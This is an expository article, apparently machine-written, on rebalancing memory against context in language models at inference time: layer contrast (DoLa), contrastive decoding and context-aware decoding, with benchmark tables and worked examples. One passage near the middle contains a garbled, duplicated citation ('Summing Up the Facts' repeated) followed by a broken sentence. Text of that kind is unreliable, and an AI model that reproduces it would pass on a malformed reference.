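# Strengthening the losing mechanism in a language model at inference time: layer contrast, context-aware decoding, head reweighting and activation addition

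## How two answers compete inside a language model, and what rebalancing assumes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Training on a very large body of writing leaves many facts in its weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The answer the model would give from its weights alone is its parametric memory, or prior. The model can also draw on its context, the text in the prompt, which may include a document, a user's correction or a page from a search engine. The two sources usually agree. In a knowledge conflict, they support different answers, and the model may output the wrong one even though the other source supplied the right one. Several families of methods try to correct such errors while the model runs by shifting the balance between the sources.

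Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested a very simple conflict between a model's memory and its context. The prompt states that "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for the capital of Poland, so the context supports London while memory supports Warsaw. They combined 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts and recorded which city appeared in each reply. Pythia-1.4b, an open research model with 1.4 billion weights, gave the city from the prompt 26% of the time and the remembered one 43% of the time.

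### Tokens, logits and layers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the older model GPT-2). At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The sum in the denominator is the same for every token, so the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If Warsaw's logit is 1 higher than London's, Warsaw is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable, regardless of the other tokens' logits. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Most comparisons use greedy decoding with the context in the prompt as the baseline.

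The logits come out of a long addition. For each token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as the sum of the initial token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. In the notation of Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, layer l performs the update

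x^l = x^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

where a^l is the output of the layer's attention block and m^l the output of its feed-forward block. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. The attention block moves information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. A head assigns a weight to each position up to the current one, mixes the information found there in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. As Elhage and colleagues showed, the heads of a layer contribute independently, so one can treat each head's output as a separate term in the sum. In the Poland prompt one head may copy "London" forward from the first sentence while another extracts the remembered capital from the position of "Poland".

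After the last layer, the model computes the logits by multiplying the final vector by an output matrix that has one row for each vocabulary entry. The final vector is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so every layer and every head makes its own contribution to the logits of "Warsaw" and "London". This decomposition is approximate, because the model rescales the vector just before the output matrix, and because later layers use the output of earlier ones, so a change to one term also changes the terms after it.

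The logit lens applies the output matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer to show which token would score highest if the model stopped there. Ortu and colleagues relied on it but noted that it can misrepresent which tokens matter, especially in early layers.

### Two answers in one sum

In a made-up example, the components that carry memory add 7 to the logit of "Warsaw", those that carry the context add 6 to the logit of "London", and everything else adds 2 to both. "Warsaw" ends at 9 and "London" at 8, so greedy decoding outputs "Warsaw" even though the context components still raise the logit of "London". Halving the memory term lowers "Warsaw" to 5.5, which makes "London" about twelve times as probable as "Warsaw".

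Measurements on real models roughly fit this picture. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, re-ran the capitals test on 31 models from four families and used the logit lens to follow the two cities through the layers. In every family, the gap between them became decisive only in the second half of the network. Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The counterfactual answer (Google) beat the remembered one (Apple) in 96% of cases. The first five of the twelve layers contributed almost nothing to the margin, and in later layers attention blocks contributed more than feed-forward blocks.

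Some of the terms in the sum are negative. Two heads in GPT-2 small accounted for almost 70% of all the contributions against the counterfactual answer, and they worked mainly by lowering the logit of "Google"; they did little to raise "Apple". Nor does memory have to be a single term. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), *Summing Up the Facts* (2024)

A study of how language models recall facts found several distinct mechanisms, each insufficient alone, that add up to the right answer.

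The location of the memory side is less settled. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, traced it to deep feed-forward layers that overwrite what attention has brought in from the context, whereas Ortu and colleagues attributed it mostly to attention. The location may well depend on the test material, since Ma, Zhang and Nie used questions with retrieved passages and Ortu and colleagues used single-sentence redefinitions.

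Which answer wins depends on how strong each mechanism is. Yu and colleagues found that the memorised answer wins more often in larger models and for countries that occur more often in the training text. Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed the effect of size across 31 models (a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and memorised answers), but the frequency effect disappeared in the largest one, Qwen3-32B. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports a similar trend in five models, where each one-unit increase in log-popularity lowered the odds of following the context by 31–40%.

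### What counts as rebalancing

Rebalancing means changing, while the model runs, how much each internal source of an answer contributes to the output. Halving the memory term in the invented example is one such change. The trained weights don't change, so switching the intervention off restores the original model.

Four methods intervene at different points. Layer contrast compares the logits of later layers with those of earlier ones and gives more weight to what the later layers added. Context-aware decoding compares the output distributions with and without the context and amplifies the difference. Head reweighting multiplies the output of a chosen attention head by a head scale s, where s = 1 leaves the head unchanged and s = 0 prunes it. Activation addition adds a steering vector, which is a fixed direction multiplied by a steering coefficient c, to the activations in the residual stream.

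Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues training on new examples, which changes the weights for every later input. Knowledge editing also changes weights, but aims to alter a single fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a well-known method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It rewrites a fact by modifying feed-forward weights. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) lists the usual tests of an edit: only the target fact changes, the change stays within a small subset of the weights, the new fact holds across rephrasings, and the model's overall quality does not drop. An edit that made London the capital of Poland would persist in every later conversation, even when the prompt doesn't say that it is.

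The two approaches can look similar within a single run. Ma and colleagues showed that a ROME edit acts approximately like a vector added to the residual stream in the direction of the desired token. In practice, the approaches differ because the editor must have the desired answer in advance, and a system that answers open questions from retrieved documents does not have it.

Rewording the prompt changes only the model's input, but its effect can be strong. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the model and the false statement fixed and varied only how they asked the question. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital in 0% of cases with the standard question-and-answer format, and in 95% when it had to complete a sentence that opened "Of course, the capital of". A rebalancing result from a single prompt format is therefore hard to interpret, because a few words may change the results as much as the intervention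 does.

### Five premises

The argument for rebalancing needs all of the following to hold.

1. The model computes the right answer, but another source outweighs it.
2. Something measurable separates the two sources, such as a layer, a head, a direction in the residual stream or the difference between two runs.
3. That measurable thing plays the same role from one input to the next.
4. Whoever applies the method knows which source should win.
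5. Strengthening that source leaves the model's other abilities intact.

Premises 2 and 3 do not always hold together. Yu and colleagues found a head in Pythia-1.4b that promoted remembered capitals, but the same intervention on it did not generalize to COUNTERFACT, a dataset of facts from many domains. A clean separation on the prompts used to find a head is therefore weak evidence of a clean separation on other prompts.

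Premise 4 is about the world outside the model, so measuring the model's internals cannot settle it. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, a model trained before the summer of 2026 has Argentina as men's football world champions, and a prompt that reports Spain's victory in the 2026 final should override that. But a false statement that an attacker has planted in a web page should not override what the model learned in training. Both cases have the same form as the Poland prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) presents a method that can steer a model towards either the prompt or what it learned in training. Choosing the direction is a separate problem, and a wrong choice yields a wrong answer even when the method works as designed.

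On premise 5, a test set of conflicts cannot reveal damage on other inputs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, drew their main test cases from prompts on which the model had ignored the context, so the intervention could hardly make those results worse. They therefore ran a separate check on cases without a conflict. Such prompts, called clean prompts, reveal part of the capability cost, which is the loss an intervention causes on inputs or skills it was not meant to change.

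### When there is nothing to strengthen

Premise 1 comes before the others, as a second invented example shows. A prompt attributes an obscure novel to Smith and asks who wrote it. The true author is Novak, but the model has stored nothing about the book. Memory adds 1 to the logit of every plausible surname, including Novak and Smith, and the context adds 6 to Smith, so greedy decoding outputs "Smith". Removing the context term lowers Smith to 1, level with Novak and thousands of others. Then multiplying the memory term by ten raises them all to 10, and they remain tied. In general, if both sources add at least as much to some rival token as to the right one, no pair of non-negative weights puts the right token ahead. A negative weight reverses a source's ranking, which helps only if that source was specifically lowering the right token's logit. Warsaw, by contrast, is recoverable because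 memory adds more to its logit than to London's.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested recall with no conflicting statement in the prompt, and found that GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights recalled 0% of book authors. When these models repeat a false author from the prompt, there is no competition to rebalance. Models with at least 1.4 billion weights recalled at least 85% of capitals and official languages, so the two answers compete in those models on the Poland prompt.

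Larger models store far more facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it given the original passage up to the answer, and as recalled if the model also answered differently worded questions about it in both directions. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither stored nor recalled fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning first. These results leave much room for methods that bring out stored facts. But they do not quite establish premise 1, because a fact can be stored in the weights and still contribute nothing to the residual stream on a given question.

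Ma and colleagues used the logit lens to read the residual stream in 500 knowledge conflicts. In 282 of them, the right answer ranked first at some layer, but the model then output something else. In 128 of those, the answer stayed in first place until the last layer. They concede that some of these reversals may be legitimate steps of reasoning. A wrong name in the passage may also rank first at some layer by chance, so 282 is better read as an upper estimate of the cases in which the model had settled on the right answer and then lost it.

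In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models and trained a linear classifier on the models' internal states to tell right answers from wrong ones. The classifier ranked the answers better than any score based on the models' output probabilities. The average relative improvement was 40%, with 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

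Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer*, give reasons to interpret such gaps carefully. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, and it answered YES every time, which is 50% accuracy. A classifier on its internal states separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between the model's own YES and NO logits already scored 0.89, so the output did distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, but a constant bias towards YES kept the model from answering NO. Correcting that single offset raised accuracy to 81%. In a second case, the model computes the answer in a form that its output matrix does not pick up, and only an intervention on the internals can help. In a third, the answer is absent, as on a maze task with paths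 too long for the model to track, where the classifier scored 0.58 and no reweighting would have helped. They also found that, when models write free-form answers, ten surface features of the answer text predicted correctness at least as well as the internal classifiers did. Much of the evidence for hidden knowledge comes from free-form answers, so some of it may reflect surface features of correct answers.

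## Contrasting later layers with earlier ones

Premise 2 requires a measurable difference between the source of the right answer and the source that outweighs it. Layer contrast uses depth as that difference. It assumes that early layers mostly supply words that fit the sentence, while later layers add the facts. If so, subtracting an early reading of the residual stream from the final one should leave mainly the facts.

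*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie et al., 2023) introduced the most influential method of this kind, Decoding by Contrasting Layers. It targets questions that come without a supplied document, where a familiar association competes with a recalled fact and both come from the trained weights.

### Expert and amateur models

DoLa borrows its arithmetic from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), who set out in *Contrastive Decoding* to improve prose rather than accuracy. Large models sometimes repeat themselves or drift off topic, and small models do so more often. Li, Holtzman and colleagues therefore ran two models on the same text, an "expert" with 13 billion weights and an "amateur" with 125 million, and scored each possible next token t by

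log p_expert(t) − log p_amateur(t)

In one example, the expert assigns much of its probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which the text already contains, and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". The amateur also assigns high probability to the repeated words, so "1961" ranks first after the subtraction.

On its own, this score fails in two ways. It can favor a nonsense token whose probability is tiny under the expert but far smaller under the amateur. In the same example, "NetMessage" had the highest score of all, with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. The score can also be too low for an obvious token. Once the first half of "unicorn" is in place, both models give the second half a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero and many bad continuations score higher.

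The plausibility threshold β guards against both failures. The method keeps a token only if

p_expert(t) ≥ β × (the probability of the expert's top token)

and Li, Holtzman and colleagues set β to 0.1. "NetMessage" falls far below the cut-off. For "unicorn" the cut-off is 0.099, and the other tokens share only 0.01 between them, so the right one is the only candidate left. In general, at β = 0.1 the contrast cannot change any token to which the expert gives more than 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the probability.

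The method did improve prose. Human judges comparing texts for coherence preferred its output 2.6 times as often as that of nucleus sampling, a standard technique that draws at random from the most probable tokens.

### How DoLa chooses a token

DoLa needs no second model because it uses an early layer of the same model as the amateur. It generates each new token in five steps.

1. It applies the logit lens to a set of candidate early layers, which gives a probability distribution q_j for each layer j. Chuang and colleagues divided the layers into two to four blocks, picked one block per task on held-out questions and used only its even-numbered layers. For the 32-layer LLaMA-7B the blocks were layers 0–15 and 16–31, where layer 0 is the initial token vector.
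2. It measures how far each q_j lies from the final distribution q_N and picks the most distant layer, M. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions p and q with their average m = (p + q)/2: JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m). It is zero when the two are identical.
3. It drops every token whose final probability is below β times that of the top token, again with β = 0.1.
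4. It gives each remaining token the score log(q_N(t) / q_M(t)).
5. It passes the scores through a softmax. In free text it also applies a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, because Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa otherwise tends to repeat earlier sentences.

The log of a softmax is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so the score in the fourth step is the final logit minus the early logit, plus a constant. Since the residual stream is a running sum, this difference is roughly what the layers after M added. DoLa therefore ranks the surviving tokens by the later layers' contributions, and the early layers matter only through the threshold.

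The choice of layer in the second step is based on an observation of LLaMA-7B. When the model answered a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, its predictions for words like "was" and "the" stopped changing around the middle layers, but its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" kept changing almost until the last layer. Chuang and colleagues checked this on 3,250 examples from a dataset of labelled names. The layer whose predictions differed most from the final layer's was layer 0 for 76% of ordinary tokens, and between layers 20 and 30 for 59% of names.

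### Seattle, Olympia and two hard cases

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the method with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is probable at every depth, but the probability of "Olympia" rises only in the higher layers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final layer gives Seattle 0.45 and Olympia 0.35, and the early layer gives them 0.40 and 0.05. Greedy decoding from the final layer outputs Seattle. The ratio of final to early probability is 0.45/0.40 = 1.125 for Seattle and 0.35/0.05 = 7 for Olympia. If these are the only two tokens above the threshold, Olympia has 86% of the probability after the softmax.

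The example works because Seattle was already probable early on. Suppose instead that neither city is probable at the early layer, with Seattle at 0.000012 and Olympia at 0.000009. The ratios become 37,500 for Seattle and about 38,900 for Olympia. Olympia still wins narrowly, but only because its early probability is three millionths lower, and these early values may be mostly noise. If they were swapped, Seattle would win by 50,000 to about 29,000.

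A third city can also lead to the wrong answer. Suppose Spokane has a probability of 0.0001 at the early layer and 0.05 at the final one, while Seattle and Olympia keep their original values. The cut-off is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, so Spokane remains a candidate, and its ratio of 500 is higher than Olympia's 7. Raising β to 0.2 would exclude Spokane, but any β above 0.78 would also exclude Olympia, making the method equivalent to greedy decoding.

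### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on the four sizes of the first LLaMA, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. The table gives scores in per cent for ordinary decoding, then for DoLa.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR News | FACTOR Wiki | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
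| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer falsely. MC1 is the share of questions on which the single correct option scores highest, and MC2 is the combined share of probability on the correct options. In FACTOR, the model must pick the one accurate continuation out of four. StrategyQA questions require several steps of reasoning about facts, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

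The gain in MC2 is much larger than most of the others, which are between one and four points. When the models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the product of the truthful and informative rates rose by 12 to 17 points. LLaMA-33B's product rose even though its truthful rate fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, because it answered "I have no comment" 8% of the time, down from 38%, and this raised its informative rate.

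The highest block of layers worked best on TruthfulQA in every model, and the lowest worked best on the other benchmarks. Chuang and colleagues attribute this difference to answer length, since short answers consist mostly of factual tokens and long ones contain many words that need no correction. But a user with no labelled questions for a new task still can't know which block to choose.

DoLa also helped MPT-7B, a model from a different family, on most of the benchmarks. But it cut the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million weights, from 41.0% to 22.2% on FACTOR News. Chuang and colleagues suggest that such a small model has learned too few facts for its layers to differ usefully, which would mean that premise 1 fails.

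### A scoring error and a wider test

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) re-tested DoLa on ten models from seven families and found an error in how the original work had scored TruthfulQA. Each multiple-choice option is several tokens long, and its score should be the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A log-probability is never positive, so an extra token can't raise the score. For this benchmark alone, Chuang and colleagues had skipped the final softmax and summed the raw log-ratios. These were positive, so longer options had an advantage, and in a number of TruthfulQA questions the longest option is the correct one.

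Chuang and colleagues had disclosed in an appendix that they omitted the softmax. LLaMA-7B's MC2 was 63.8% without it and 52.2% with it, and they kept the version that scored higher. Da Silva and colleagues showed how much a length bias alone can raise the score. They took the ordinary final logits, shifted them so that all were positive, added 20 to each and summed them without a softmax. LLaMA-7B's MC2 rose from 41% to 62% without any layer contrast, the same as for DoLa without the softmax.

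With correct scoring, most of the gains disappear. The table again gives ordinary decoding first and DoLa second, in per cent.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR News |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
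| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only the first LLaMA gains on all three measures. Pythia gains on TruthfulQA but loses on FACTOR, and Qwen 2 72B loses 17 points on MC2. The result for Qwen 2 7B is uncertain because an appendix to the same paper reports lower baselines for that model, which would turn its TruthfulQA losses into gains of one or two points.

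If anything, these figures overstate DoLa's performance, because Da Silva and colleagues tried four ranges of layers and six values of β for each model and reported the best setting. Even LLaMA-7B's gain depended on setting β to 0, which removes the threshold. At the usual β = 0.1, MC1 stayed at about 25% and MC2 reached only 44%.

Da Silva and colleagues found a possible reason by using the logit lens to follow the correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions through the layers of each model. In most models, both answers had low probabilities through most of the network, then rose sharply at the same layer, as in the second invented case above. They found no pattern in the models' architecture that explained this. They also used saved checkpoints of OLMo to test whether a second stage of pretraining was responsible, but the joint spike was already there after the first 100 billion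 tokens of training.

For premise 2, this means that depth separates the right source from the wrong one in the first LLaMA, in Pythia on one benchmark, and hardly anywhere else in the sample. The choice of benchmark may contribute, because a popular misconception is also something the model learned, and there is little reason to expect it to appear in earlier layers than the truth. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the gap between two capitals becomes decisive only in the second half of the network. This is compatible with the explanation above, since the later layers can decide between two answers even if both emerge there.

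Confident mistakes are especially hard to correct. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared right and wrong answers to which models gave an average probability of at least 0.95 per token. For both kinds, the models settled on the final token in the last 15% of the layers, and the paths up to that point overlapped. In the wrong answers, the correct name usually ranked far down the vocabulary, so premise 1 fails as well. Five remedies that don't change the weights, including DoLa, removed at most about 8% of these errors when required to preserve at least 97% of the correct answers. We would expect a similar result from DoLa's threshold alone, since at β = 0.1 DoLa can't change a token with a probability above 0.91.

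### Why the early layer has so little to offer

With joint spikes, an early layer carries no information about either answer, and later measurements suggest that this is usual in newer models. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 trivia questions and compared the final distribution with the one from DoLa's early layer. The average entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, was 1.37 for the final distribution and 11.75 for the early one. The highest possible entropy for the model's 128,256-token vocabulary is ln 128,256 ≈ 11.76, so the early distribution was almost uniform. On average, fewer than one of its top 25 tokens was also among the final layer's top 25.

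Li, Holtzman and colleagues had already worked out that if the amateur gives every token the same probability, the subtraction removes a constant and the method picks the expert's most probable token. DoLa is then the same as greedy decoding, apart from the repetition penalty. This would explain the rows in the table above where nothing changed.

The logit lens is part of the problem. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the residual stream in early layers may hold information, such as word position, in directions that the output matrix does not read, and the lens then returns gibberish. The tuned lens is a known remedy that trains a separate translation for each layer to bring its reading as close as possible to the model's final output. It probably wouldn't fix DoLa, though, because this training also tends to shrink the difference between early and final readings that DoLa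 needs.

The search for the most distant layer also adapts little from token to token. In Llama 3.1 8B, Yu, Lee and colleagues found that it always chose the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when the candidates came from the upper half of the network and layer 0 when they came from the lower half. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) report a similar result for the first LLaMA-7B, where DoLa chose layer 16 in more than 80% of TruthfulQA cases.

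### Later methods

Several groups have tried to build a better amateur. Yu, Lee and colleagues made a weakened copy of the model by removing a few middle layers and running the rest, including the final layers. To decide which layers to remove, they deleted one at a time and chose those whose removal most hurt performance on TruthfulQA validation questions. The copy's distribution was much closer to the full model's, with an entropy of 2.27 and 15.5 of the top 25 tokens in common.

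Their factual gains are nevertheless small. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct answers rose from 67.0% to 67.5% on TriviaQA and from 37.0% to 37.6% on Natural Questions. The gain in mathematics was larger, from 77.2% to 81.4% on GSM8K. The largest gain was in the truthful-and-informative score on TruthfulQA, which rose from 37% to 79%, but it has little to do with recalling facts. The prompt allows the answer "I have no comment", which earns full marks for truthfulness and none for information. The contrast made the model add a short reason after that sentence, and the automatic judges then gave full marks for both. The method also improved a Mistral model's scores, by one point on TriviaQA and 2.6 on GSM8K.

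Sakai and colleagues kept DoLa's formula but chose the early layer by looking at attention weights. One of their rules picks the layer whose attention is most concentrated on a few earlier words. They tested ten models from the LLaMA, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families, the broadest test of any DoLa successor covered here. On LLaMA-7B, this rule scored 62.8% on MC2, compared with 56.5% for DoLa, but on Mistral 7B the two methods tied at 56.3%. With LLaMA-65B on the Wikipedia half of FACTOR, every contrast method did worse than plain decoding.

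Their comparison with plain decoding is harder to interpret. They followed the original evaluation protocol and found that DoLa raised Mistral 7B's MC2 from 48% to 56%. Da Silva and colleagues measured 48% for DoLa on that model with the softmax and 63% without it, so length may account for some of the gain. Sakai and colleagues used only multiple-choice tests and say the next step is to test free text.

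In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite, that errors arise in the deep layers. They found that removing some of these layers improved accuracy. Their method, DeLask, tracks how the token probabilities change from one layer to the next. When a layer reverses the direction of the previous change, DeLask weakens that layer's effect by blending its output with the previous layer's. On Llama 3 8B, this raised TruthfulQA MC1 from 39.7% to 41.7% and left MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, almost unchanged at 65.4%.

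DoLa, a baseline in the same experiments, did worse than ordinary decoding on all nine measures for Llama 3 8B. MMLU fell from 65.3% to 61.4%, and CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, fell from 67.4% to 62.9%. Li, You and colleagues used default settings throughout, so a tuned DoLa might have lost less. They tested only Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, so their results don't show whether DeLask works outside the Llama family. One method gains by amplifying late layers and another by damping some of them, which is further evidence that depth alone is a poor way to identify the factual source.

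Another successor, SLED, nudges the final logits in small steps in the direction of the difference between late and early logits (*Decoding Uncertainty*, 2025). Its two settings need tuning. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports choosing them separately for each model by grid search on GSM8K. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes other variants that extrapolate the trend in token probabilities beyond the last layer, or adjust the decoding according to how much the layers' distributions differ.

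None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of the contrast from the rest of the procedure. When a model samples tokens at random, the threshold can have a large effect because it removes improbable tokens and so brings the output closer to greedy decoding. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributes the whole gain in free text to this effect in models that take images as well as text. It recommends greedy decoding and contrasts without meaningful structure as controls. Chuang and colleagues used random sampling in their test of chatbot answers, where GPT-4 rated DoLa above the baseline, so part of DoLa's advantage there may come from the threshold.

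When the contrast works, it favours what the model recalls from its weights, which is not always the right source for the answer. If Ma and colleagues are right that deep feed-forward layers overwrite information from the context, amplifying the later layers will push the answer further towards memory. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024), which covers DoLa among other methods, warns that improving factuality can make a model less faithful to the context.

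## Contrasting the output with and without the context

Layer contrast is meant to separate the context from the model's memory by depth, but in newer models the two rarely differ by depth. Context-aware decoding (CAD) instead runs the same model on the same question twice, once with the supplied document and once without it, and treats the difference as the document's contribution. The run without the document gives the prior directly, so there is no need to guess which layer or head holds it. CAD also pushes the output towards the context and away from memory, which is the opposite direction to DoLa.

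### How the method works

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han et al., 2023) introduced CAD for models that ignore a document in the prompt. In its example, the document lists Argentina's World Cup victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still gives the total as "Two", partly because its training text is out of date.

CAD generates each token in four steps.

1. It computes p_ctx(t), the probability of token t when the prompt holds the document, the question and the answer so far.
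2. It computes p_prior(t), the probability of the same token when the prompt holds only the question and the answer so far.
3. It gives each token the score p_ctx(t) × (p_ctx(t) / p_prior(t))^α.
4. It rescales the scores so that they sum to 1, then takes the highest or samples from them.

The contrast strength α sets how far the output moves away from the prior, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In terms of logits, the third step computes (1 + α) × z_ctx(t) − α × z_prior(t).

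The logarithm of the ratio p_ctx / p_prior is the pointwise mutual information between the document and the token, given the question. It is zero when the document leaves the token's probability unchanged and positive when the document raises it. The log of the score is log p_ctx plus α times this quantity, so a token can get the highest score because it is probable with the document or because the document made it much more probable. Shi and colleagues note that image generators already used the same arithmetic, called classifier-free guidance.

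The original definition of CAD lacks DoLa's plausibility threshold, so any token in the vocabulary can score highest if the document raises its probability by a large enough factor.

The second run adds little computation because its prompt omits the document. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted 1.18 times as many tokens for context-aware decoding (CAD) as for plain sampling. But CAD needs the model's full output probabilities, which commercial interfaces often hide.

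### The results of 2023

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on summaries and on two tests of knowledge conflict, MemoTrap and NQ-Swap. In MemoTrap, the model must complete a proverb with an unusual word, for example by ending "Better late than" with "early". NQ-Swap takes questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with Wikipedia passages, and replaces the answer in each passage with a random name of the same kind. The model scores a point for repeating the replacement. The table gives exact match (EM), the percentage of answers that match a reference answer word for word, first for greedy decoding and then for CAD at α = 1.

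| Model | MemoTrap | NQ-Swap | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 28.4 → 41.0 | 14.7 → 29.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 37.1 → 57.3 | 16.1 → 36.8 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
| LLaMA 30B | 25.8 → 50.6 | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0 → 88.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

CAD's gain on both conflict tests grew with model size across seven sizes of OPT. CAD also helped the first three models on the unaltered Natural Questions, where the passage is correct. These models used passages very poorly. LLaMA 30B gave the expected answer to fewer than a quarter of the questions, even with the right passage in its prompt. FLAN-T5, whose instruction training had included Natural Questions, scored 85.5% without CAD and three points lower with it.

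For summaries of news articles, Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5, and CAD improved all eight models they tested. On one set of articles, CNN-DM, LLaMA 30B's overlap with human summaries rose from 25.8 to 31.8 and its score for factual consistency from 76.8 to 87.8. The baseline was random sampling, but Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *ADACAD*, found that greedy decoding produced much better CNN-DM summaries, so they used it for every method. Llama 3 70B then scored 91.4 for factual consistency without CAD and 91.0 with it. CAD still helped on TofuEval, where the model must summarise meeting and interview transcripts with a focus on a given topic. It raised the same model's score from 76.7 to 83.9, and from 61.2 to 73.6 on topics marginal to the transcript. CAD also greatly improved the news summaries of Mistral 7B, the weakest summariser in the comparison.

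### The Poland prompt again

Suppose that without the false statement the model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.80 and London 0.05, and that with it the values are 0.50 and 0.40 (all four numbers are invented). Greedy decoding outputs Warsaw. The statement has multiplied London's probability by 8 and Warsaw's by 0.625, so the odds of London against Warsaw under CAD are

(0.40 / 0.50) × (8 / 0.625)^α = 0.8 × 12.8^α

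London and Warsaw tie when 12.8^α = 1.25, or α ≈ 0.09. London leads by 2.9 to 1 at α = 0.5 and by about 10 to 1 at α = 1. A very small contrast is enough here because the statement had already brought London close to Warsaw. The usual settings of 0.5 and 1 are far larger than this prompt needs, and the excess also affects every other token in the vocabulary.

### From the prior to the context and beyond

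Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, place CAD in a more general family of distributions. Multiplying out CAD's score gives p_ctx^(1+α) × p_prior^(−α), and writing τ for 1 + α turns this into

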